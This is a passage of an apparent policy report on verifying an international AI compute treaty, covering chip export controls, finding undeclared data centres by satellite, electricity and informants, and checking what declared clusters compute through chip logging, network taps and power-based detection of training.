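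Until recently this was generally legal. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. A new rule from the bureau took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or some 20 other countries.

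The rule sets a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 16,000 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit and the strictest of the proposed treaty limits. A renter could therefore exceed that limit while staying within the American rule.

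According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's limit covers linked data centres together, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting a large customer across several sites that work as one. The limit also applies to chips installed earlier if their owner changes how they are used. Providers already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

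Enforcement relies mostly on paperwork. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shell companies can defeat these checks, as they did in the smuggling cases. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had asked Congress for a law giving it this power, which suggests it doubted that it already had the power.

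The host countries may be better placed to check. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A treaty registry could also record the owner and main users of each large cluster. Inspectors would still have to check at the data centre what those users compute.

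### What an agreement would change

The United States enforces these controls without China's help and against its wishes. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them openly once the chips have crossed the border. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for such chips in a partial search of three online marketplaces. American officials cannot inspect the buyers, and the Chinese government has no reason to hand over customs data.

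US policy has also shifted. The Trump administration said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, but in January 2026 a House committee voted 42–2 to tighten export licensing, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By November Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 in China. A company deciding whether to invest in tracking, or a Malaysian official deciding whether to cooperate, could not easily tell which policy would last.

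If China joined a treaty, it would have to register the chips on its territory, and its police could close the grey market. Chinese and Malaysian customs could compare records. Private smuggling would probably fall a great deal, because smugglers would have to hide from the authorities at both ends of the route. Members could also buy chips legally for permitted work, so they would have less reason to pay smugglers, who can charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

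An agreement would be less effective against a government that wanted chips for its own secret programme. Such a government could under-report a domestic factory's output or declare working chips as scrap. The chips would not cross a border, and delay measurements would still place them in the right country. Only foreign inspectors could catch this, by counting chips at the factory and at the declared sites and comparing the two counts often.

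The United States would have to accept the same treatment. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so Chinese inspectors would have many chips to count in American-owned data centres. Nvidia's software could not serve as the treaty's tracking system as it stands, because Nvidia runs the service that checks the signatures, and China would be unlikely to accept an American company's word on where the chips are. The parties would need a checking service that both could audit, and Huawei's chips would need the same kind of keys.

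The registry would also start out incomplete, because hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are already in China. Most of those that arrived in 2024 were Hopper-generation chips, which cannot sign the evidence that Nvidia's service checks. The current owners of the smuggled chips broke no Chinese law by buying them and might declare them if the United States promised not to demand them back. Inspectors would have to look for undeclared chips at the sites where they run.

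## Finding undeclared data centres by satellite, electricity use and informants

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, like the one in the example run, draws 130 to 150 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart and to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Almost all of this power turns into heat, which has to leave the building as fast as the chips produce it. A state can hide the chips inside a plain building, but other states can still watch from outside, without its consent, for the power coming in and the heat going out. Arms control treaties call such monitoring national technical means.

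However, chips are becoming more energy-efficient, so the same computing power uses less electricity each year and is harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart estimate that efficiency improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, in four years a cluster as powerful as 100,000 H100s would need only about 20 megawatts.

### Reading a satellite image

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers find and measure sites for its public database. They start with news reports, company announcements, permits and earlier databases, which usually give at least a town or county. They then search satellite images of the area for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The first is cooling units, boxes or towers with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. The second is a row of backup generators, which appear as narrow rectangles along the building's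 side. The third is a nearby substation, which lowers the voltage of power from the grid. In the United States the substation usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables, while in China it is often indoors.

The cooling equipment is the most useful of the three because its size depends on how much heat the chips produce. Researchers estimate how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate

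IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses, and the overhead allows for the heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI uses a model to estimate their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Epoch AI assumes that total power at Google's sites is at most 1.2 times IT power, so this building's IT power should be between 175 and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the whole site at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. At that ratio, the building could house roughly 150,000 to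 180,000 H100-equivalents.

Satellite images do not show which chips a data centre contains. Researchers usually infer the type from the site's owner, its opening date and the chips that company was buying at the time. The type makes a large difference to computing power per megawatt. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Amazon's site in New Carlisle has about 790.

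Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, although product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. The 1.4 figure may be slightly optimistic, because Epoch tuned its model on some of the data it used to measure the error. It has also made larger errors, such as estimating 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, after mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 can show that a state has a very large undeclared cluster, but not whether a site limited to 100,000 chips holds 90,000 or 110,000.

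The database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when it opened in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By 3 December 2026 its coverage had risen to an estimated 46%, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so the capacity it leaves out is not necessarily hidden. These figures don't measure how well the method would find a secret site, because most of the leads came from owners who announced their projects or applied for permits, which a state breaking a treaty would not do.

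### Known sites and unknown ones

Satellite images are very good for checking an owner's claims about a known site. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, gives an example from the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman. An image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

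The report's other case is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. The company had permission for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began to dismantle the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. A treaty body could similarly use images to check a declared site's power supply against its declaration.

Finding an unknown site is much harder. FAS considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to this, because even a very large data centre may look too much like other industrial buildings, and a smaller one may occupy an existing building. Clouds can also hide a site for long periods. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one complete set covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost at least $144 million. The United States and China have their own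 satellites, but people or software would still have to examine all the images.

Undeclared data centres are easiest to find during construction, when builders clear land, lay foundations and install cooling equipment. According to FAS, most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so satellites pass over many times. Images of the unfinished foundations may show where the rows of chips will go. Analysts could also use archived images to study sites built before the treaty began.

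Thermal images can show whether a finished site is working. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published one at 3.5-metre resolution of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, showing heat from its cooling systems and substations. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared particularly promising against concealed sites, because a building's heat is difficult to mask. But they note that an operator could put the site underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. Heat alone also would not distinguish AI chips from the computers in a bitcoin mine.

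Radar satellites send out their own pulses, so they work at night and through clouds. Analysts can compare radar images taken from the same orbit on different dates to find changes too small to notice in an ordinary picture, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York article on nuclear monitoring. This could reveal digging or regular traffic at a site that is supposed to be empty, but it cannot show what is inside.

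### How small a site can be found

In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier that picks out data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s.

This result proves little. The sample included only four small data centres, and a program that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the sample contained. If there were 20, a program that misses one large site in seven would still have a 5% chance of finding all of them. The sample also consisted of known sites, which may look quite different from sites that a government has tried to hide.

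A better reason to expect sites below 10 megawatts to be hard to find is that they can use more ordinary cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with cooling units much like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

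Koopmanschap and Barten judge how well three methods would work at each size, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Method | Concealment | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Works | Works | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Satellite images | Active | Partly works | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Aerial images | None | Works | Works | Partly works | Probably fails |
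| Aerial images | Active | Partly works | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Electricity monitoring | None | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Probably fails |
| Electricity monitoring | Active | Partly works | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and the entries for concealed sites are the least certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that active concealment has not been studied enough and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from more angles, but a state can keep them out of its airspace.

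How much the gaps matter depends on the treaty's limit. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days and 10^25 FLOP in 29. Even 1,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. A state could therefore break a strict limit at a site that all three methods would probably miss. It would need a much larger site to break the most lenient limits, at 10^27 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 chips would be difficult but not impossible to hide. About a million chips have no known owner, which gives a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

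### Electricity records

A power company knows how much electricity each customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use less at night, while a data centre's demand stays high and nearly flat. Monitors could get usage records from cooperative power companies or, as Wasil and colleagues note, through espionage. They could then roughly estimate how many FLOP the site had performed from the total energy it used.

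But a high, steady load does not prove that a site is a data centre, because aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The largest use up to 500 megawatts, enough for more than 300,000 H100s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can quickly check the results of a mine's calculations, which gives owners a good way to show that their sites really are mines. An owner whose mine produced far less than its electricity use implied would have to explain the difference.

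There are far more innocent explanations for a smaller site's electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A site with 100 H100s uses about 0.1 megawatts, which is ordinary for a mid-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of such businesses.

An operator can avoid the grid by generating power on site. Scher and Thiergart observe that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state with naval reactors could probably power a large secret cluster. On-site generation is also becoming common at legitimate data centres, which makes it less suspicious. But it creates other signs to look for. A gas plant producing 140 megawatts of electricity at 40% efficiency would also release about 210 megawatts of heat. The site would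 then give off two and a half times as much heat as the chips alone, and it would need a pipeline or constant fuel deliveries. A reactor needs little fuel but gives off even more heat for the same electricity.

Other physical signals are weaker. The heavy data traffic between chips during training stays inside the building, and an operator can cut any outside connections. Sensors in the ground can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even at an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are useful mainly for confirming a suspicion. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found in simulations that a power meter at a known site can be used to distinguish training from inference, but monitors have to find the site before they can install one.

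### A data centre on the seabed

Putting a data centre underwater can defeat some detection methods, but it also creates new risks for the state hiding it. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and they failed about an eighth as often as servers on land. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan with about 400 servers each. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could hide the equivalent of 100,000 H100s underwater.

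They found that power and cooling would not be serious obstacles. Existing undersea cables carry far more than the 150 to 200 megawatts the cluster would need, and seawater removes heat cheaply. At 2 megawatts per capsule, which is more than anyone has verifiably run fully underwater, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

Maintenance is the hardest part of running a secret data centre on the seabed. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a connector or cleaning a fibre, which they cannot do inside a sealed capsule underwater. The state would have to install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays. Teague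 and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced government that cared more about secrecy than efficiency would attempt it.

Once the capsules were running, they would be hard to find. Ordinary cameras and radar cannot detect them at a depth of 35 metres, and the heat would disperse before reaching the surface. Even at 200 megawatts under unfavourable conditions, a current of 0.17 metres per second would keep surface warming below 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. Most open coastal waters move faster than that. A calm lake would be a worse hiding place, because its surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C.

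Microphones in the water might pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 kilometres. Monitors would usually have to place the microphones inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. They would also have to distinguish the sound from that of ships, wind farms and pumping stations, which hum at the same frequencies.

Construction would be much easier to notice. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills to building the capsules, and satellites can see their shipyards. About 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables. These ships carry tracking transponders, and radar satellites can spot a ship whose transponder is off. A state could avoid detection during construction by finishing the work before the treaty began, but it would still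 have to send ships for repairs.

Teague and colleagues therefore consider the seabed a less likely choice than an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Lorries can deliver chips to such a building, staff can come and go, and technicians can reach every cable. It might be easier to detect once running, but its construction would attract little attention. Monitors should probably be more concerned about industrial estates than the seabed.

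### People who know

A secret project also needs people, and any of them may report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the technical paper on GPT-4, 529 in the one on Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could report a breach, such as the data centres' builders and technicians. If each of 287 people had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.995^287, or 76%. With a staff of 50, it would be 22%.

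A real programme would probably keep its secret better. A government would choose loyal people, watch them closely and tell each of them as little as possible. It may also need fewer people as AI systems take over research, though Baker and colleagues expect some human involvement to remain, such as building maintenance.

Whistleblower programmes can encourage people to report by offering anonymity, legal protection and money. Wasil and colleagues cite the American financial regulator's programme, which awarded $83 million to three people whose information led to a $415 million settlement with the bank Merrill Lynch. But people who report on a bank can rely on courts to protect them, while an engineer who reports on a secret state programme may face prison. The employer could also prevent staff from contacting anyone. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in person, so that nobody has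 to arrange a suspicious meeting, but the state would have to allow this, and the meetings would include only employees it had declared. Scher and colleagues hope that some insiders would come forward because they feared superintelligence.

In interviews, inspectors look for people who give the truth away unintentionally, for example by contradicting a colleague. This works less well when staff are good at lying. To protect commercial and military secrets, inspectors would have to keep to questions agreed in advance, but this would also make it easier for staff to prepare. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that better lie detection would make interviews more credible. Baker and colleagues agree but do not recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it.

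National intelligence agencies can recruit spies, intercept messages, break into computers, and look for unusual hiring or payments for chips, all without permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work, according to Baker and colleagues. States with weaker agencies could partly rely on the United States and China watching each other. But an agency may withhold its evidence to protect a source, leaving other parties unable to check the accusation. Agencies also make mistakes. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British agencies reported stocks of banned weapons that did not exist.

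Informants are more useful when the hiding place is elaborate, because building it takes more outsiders. An undersea data centre needs shipyards and cable companies, and one inside a mountain needs tunnellers. An ordinary industrial building involves fewer outsiders, but someone still has to supply its transformers and cooling units. Baker and colleagues suggest asking such suppliers for their records, since data centres contain many specialised parts besides chips.

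### Combining the evidence

No single method finds everything, so proposals usually combine several. Suppose satellite images have a 50% chance of revealing a particular hidden site, electricity records 40% and informants 30%. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79

This 79% is much better than any of the three methods achieves alone, but it assumes that they fail independently. That may be true for a careless operator, but a government that hides a site underground will probably also generate its own power and vet its staff.

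Suppose half of all violators are careless, and the three methods find 90%, 70% and 50% of their sites. The other half are careful, and each method finds only 10% of their sites. The averages are still 50%, 40% and 30%, but together the methods now find 98.5% of the careless violators' sites and only 27% of the careful ones', or 63% overall. The most determined states are the most important to catch, and the relevant figure for them is 27%.

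Monitors also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose they screen 20,000 buildings, five of which are secret data centres, with a method that flags 80% of data centres and 2% of other buildings. It would flag four data centres and about 400 other buildings, so only about one in a hundred flagged buildings would be a secret data centre. Loosening the criteria to catch the fifth would flag even more buildings.

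A second method can shorten the list. If electricity records also flag 80% of the data centres on it but only 5% of the other buildings, about three data centres and 20 other buildings remain. This again assumes that the two methods make independent errors. A refrigerated warehouse has large cooling units and a steady load at all hours, so both methods would probably flag it for the same reason. The second method also removes about one of the four data centres from the list, and monitors would then have no reason to visit it.

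Analysts can investigate the remaining suspected sites by ordering sharper images and checking permits and company records, and spies can make enquiries. The MIRI draft also provides for challenge inspections, which are site visits prompted by one party's suspicion. Inspectors could visit all 23 sites within months. If the treaty's limit were low enough to cover sites with 100 chips, they would have to screen millions of businesses. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would then give them thousands of buildings to visit, almost none of which would hold an undeclared data centre.

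## Checking what a declared data centre is computing

Inspectors who know where a data centre is still have to find out what its chips are doing. The same H100 chips can answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden model the next, and a visitor walking between the racks would see no difference. The owner could prove that it had complied by handing over its code, data and weights, but then the inspectors' government could run the model itself. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check what an owner says it is computing without revealing the code, data or weights.

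Inspectors have to establish that no forbidden training took place. Most proposals do this through what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The owner reports how its chips' time was used, inspectors check the report, and the time left unexplained must be too short for a forbidden run. The lower the treaty's limit on training compute, the more exact the records have to be. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 79% of them, which would be hard to overlook. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 0.8%, and one of 10^24 FLOP less than 0.1%.

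### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out an early version of such bookkeeping. It relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. The same file always gives the same code, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with that code. A developer who hands over a hash therefore commits to the file without revealing it.

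1. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy. The chip keeps the hash or sends it, signed, to a server that the inspectors trust. An owner who knew the moment in advance could swap in harmless weights.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the data in the order of use, the settings, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. The inspectors receive only hashes of these files.
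3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer has to name the transcript it belongs to.
4. The developer loads the real files into a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Software there confirms that the files match the hashes. It then starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the results. Small rounding differences build up even between honest runs, so the software accepts a close match.
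5. The same cluster adds up the run's total compute, or tests the finished model, and reports only whether the developer kept the rules.

A snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers, so a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same one. A snapshot from the chip that matches the transcript is therefore strong evidence that the chip performed the run the transcript describes.

Re-running everything would take as much computing as the original training, so inspectors would re-run a sample. Suppose they choose 1% of the segments between checkpoints at random, and 300 segments in the transcript are false. By the same calculation as for missing chips, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. With only 30 false segments, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would have to re-run almost 10% of all segments to get back to 95%.

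This calculation assumes that re-running always exposes a false segment, which nobody has shown. The method grew out of "proof of learning", a technique for settling who owns a model, and other researchers have since passed its tests with forged records. Forgery is a harder problem for a treaty, because the cheating developer has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before a run starts, and keeping some of the inspectors' tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, but neither measure proves that re-running would always catch a forgery.

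Inspectors also have to examine enough chips. In Shavit's example, the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. They would have to examine 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of chips to examine rises with the world's computing capacity and falls as the limit on training runs rises. The table applies the same method to 50 million H100-equivalents, roughly what the world would have at the end of 2026 if recent growth continued.

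| Limit on training | Chips to examine each year | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 million | 3,800 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 380,000 | 380 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3,800 | 4 |

These figures are for runs of at least twice the limit, because a run that barely exceeds it leaves almost no incriminating snapshots. They also allow a month after the run ends for detection, by which time the weights could have been copied anywhere. Inspectors would need ten times as many visits to catch a run when it is a tenth of the way to the limit.

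The scheme covers only chips with the logging firmware, and many chips already sold lack the security features it needs. Shavit also had no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and so would have exempted some chips from logging at first.

### Chips, cables and meters

Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance by itself. Three further layers are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Their analysis covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

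| | Features on the chip | Network taps | Analog sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The chip's record of its code, memory and activity | Data in the cables between chips or out of the building | Electric current, power or other physical readings |
| What comes out | Signed statements or hashes of what ran | Hashes or checks of the traffic against the declared work | An estimate of how much computing took place, or what kind |
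| What could leak | Weights, data and code, if the feature has a flaw | Customers' messages and parts of the model's calculations | Clues to the model's design, sometimes to users' text |
| Main unsolved problem | Showing that a chip has no hidden flaw | Matching traffic to a workload, with taps that resist attack | Keeping the unexplained remainder small |
| Fit with existing chips | Insecure chips may need replacing | Possible for some versions | Possible, but analysis needs a trusted cluster |

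The on-chip layer would eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Some of its parts are already common because they protect customers, such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing, which hides code and data even from the machine's owner. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined state, and a rival government would also have to trust the company that made them. Researchers have hidden faults in chips by changing only the impurities in the silicon, not the visible layout.

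Network taps avoid much of this problem because they are separate devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the most detailed design. A gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would hash all the content passing through and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the developer would store the originals. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the developer to produce the matching content in a secure cluster. As with missing chips, if 0.1% of the records were false, about 3,000 checks would very probably find at least one false record, however many records there are.

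The gateway also protects each side from the other, so neither has to trust the other's processors. It rewrites the free fields in message headers and evens out the timing, both of which a developer could otherwise use to smuggle information out. Simple glass splitters in the optical fibre give the developer a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the developer can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left.

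So far this is a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The device would make it hard to send the results of forbidden training out of the building through the cables, but it would not stop the training itself. Guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried the results out on a disk.

A tap next to each chip could reveal more. In the FlexHEG design, a separate processor in a sealed case checks what the chip is doing, and the case destroys the processor's secret keys if someone opens it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the processor could count FLOP, record hashes of the training data or show that certain operations did not take place. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then attach it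 to existing chips.

### What a power meter can limit

Every operation uses energy, so a site's electricity use limits how much computing it can do. If inspectors know how much energy the declared work needs, they can subtract it from the site's total and see whether any is left for hidden work. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls.

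Suppose each declared operation could cost anywhere from 0.8 to 1 picojoule. An owner who runs the declared work at 0.8 can let the inspectors believe that it cost 1, and spend the other 0.2 on something else. If hidden operations also cost 0.8 each, the owner can hide one for every four it declares. In general,

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

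The overhead is the power the machine uses for everything except computing, such as cooling. Hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. In the worst case, a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. This is a cautious upper bound that real hardware might not reach, but they found a schedule that would hide at least 41%. A power meter alone is therefore a weak check on the amount of computing.

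The bound falls to 5.9% under the strictest conditions considered, in which inspectors can also re-run the declared work at a known chip setting. If the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, up to 5.9 × 10^18 operations a second could go unnoticed. That is enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in two days and 10^25 in 20 days, but 10^27 would take more than five years. So even the best version of this check would be useful only for the lenient limits, unless inspectors had other evidence about the kind of work being done.

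### Recognising training from outside

Training has a physical rhythm that helps to identify it. The chips calculate together, exchange results, update the weights and start again, about once a second in a large run. Serving customers is less regular because requests arrive at different times. Four studies from 2026 tested whether a monitor could use such differences.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a program to detect AI training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, power draw and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and repeatedly tried to fool the program. It identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall. They then tested it on each of 20 families of disguise after leaving that family out of the program's training data. Accuracy averaged 92%, but was only 43–87%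 on the hardest disguises. The owner controls the software that supplies the readings, so a treaty would need tamper-proof hardware to prevent forged data.

An outside sensor avoids that weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models new to their program. Of the four disguises they tested, three hardly affected the results. The fourth cut detection to 48–88% until they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the weights change. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

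Both of these programs need examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a monitor that uses recordings of an H200's supply current during permitted work and flags anything that doesn't match. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, though the chip was idle for most of that time.

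A meter on a whole building gives a much blurrier signal. In simulations of site-level power by Kimpson and colleagues, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs. The best disguise hid a run in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a day of readings still revealed at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small experiments, this disguise increased the compute needed for the same result by 93–267%.

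| Study | What it measured | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, nine chip types | 98.2% accuracy overall | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected in the hardest case, at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current to one H200 | 1 false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second periods detected |
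| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |

These results are good for a first year of experiments, but they fall far short of what a treaty would need. Kimpson's test model had 168 million parameters, several thousand times fewer than a frontier model, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. Kimpson also did not test the disguise that worked best against the other two programs.

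False alarms would also increase with the number of chips. At Kimpson's rate, a site with 100,000 individually monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore alarms unless many chips triggered them at the same time. That seems reasonable, since a large run keeps thousands of chips synchronised, but Kimpson tested only one chip.

The recording of permitted work is another weak point. If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the monitor may treat training as normal. In one test, adding 18 five-second periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm threshold was enough to make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training run. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so nothing appeared wrong. Inspectors would have to control the recording and regularly run their own training, including some that closely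 resembles permitted work, to check that the monitor still detects it.

### Limiting the links between chips

A treaty could make training physically impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging the corrections to its weights, called gradients, which are about as large as the model, whereas chips that serve customers send out only text. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

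At the earlier figure of 50 tokens a second per H100, a group of 128 would produce 6,400 tokens a second. Cankaya and colleagues note that services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, which brings the total to roughly 10 megabits a second. For the example model with a trillion parameters, one set of gradients at two bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes, which would take more than 18 days to send at 10 megabits a second. An ordinary large training run exchanges a set of gradients about once a second.

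A single group of 128 H100s could still train a model by itself, but slowly. At 40% utilisation, it would need 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and 23 days to reach 10^23, the MIRI draft's limit for post-training. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody added cables or enlarged the groups, and training methods that exchange data less often would weaken the limit on connections between groups.

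The main advantage is that inspectors need to see the wiring but not the code, data or weights. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing equipment would be enough. The drawback is that the owner could no longer switch a building from serving models to permitted training without asking someone to reconnect it.

### Reinforcement learning

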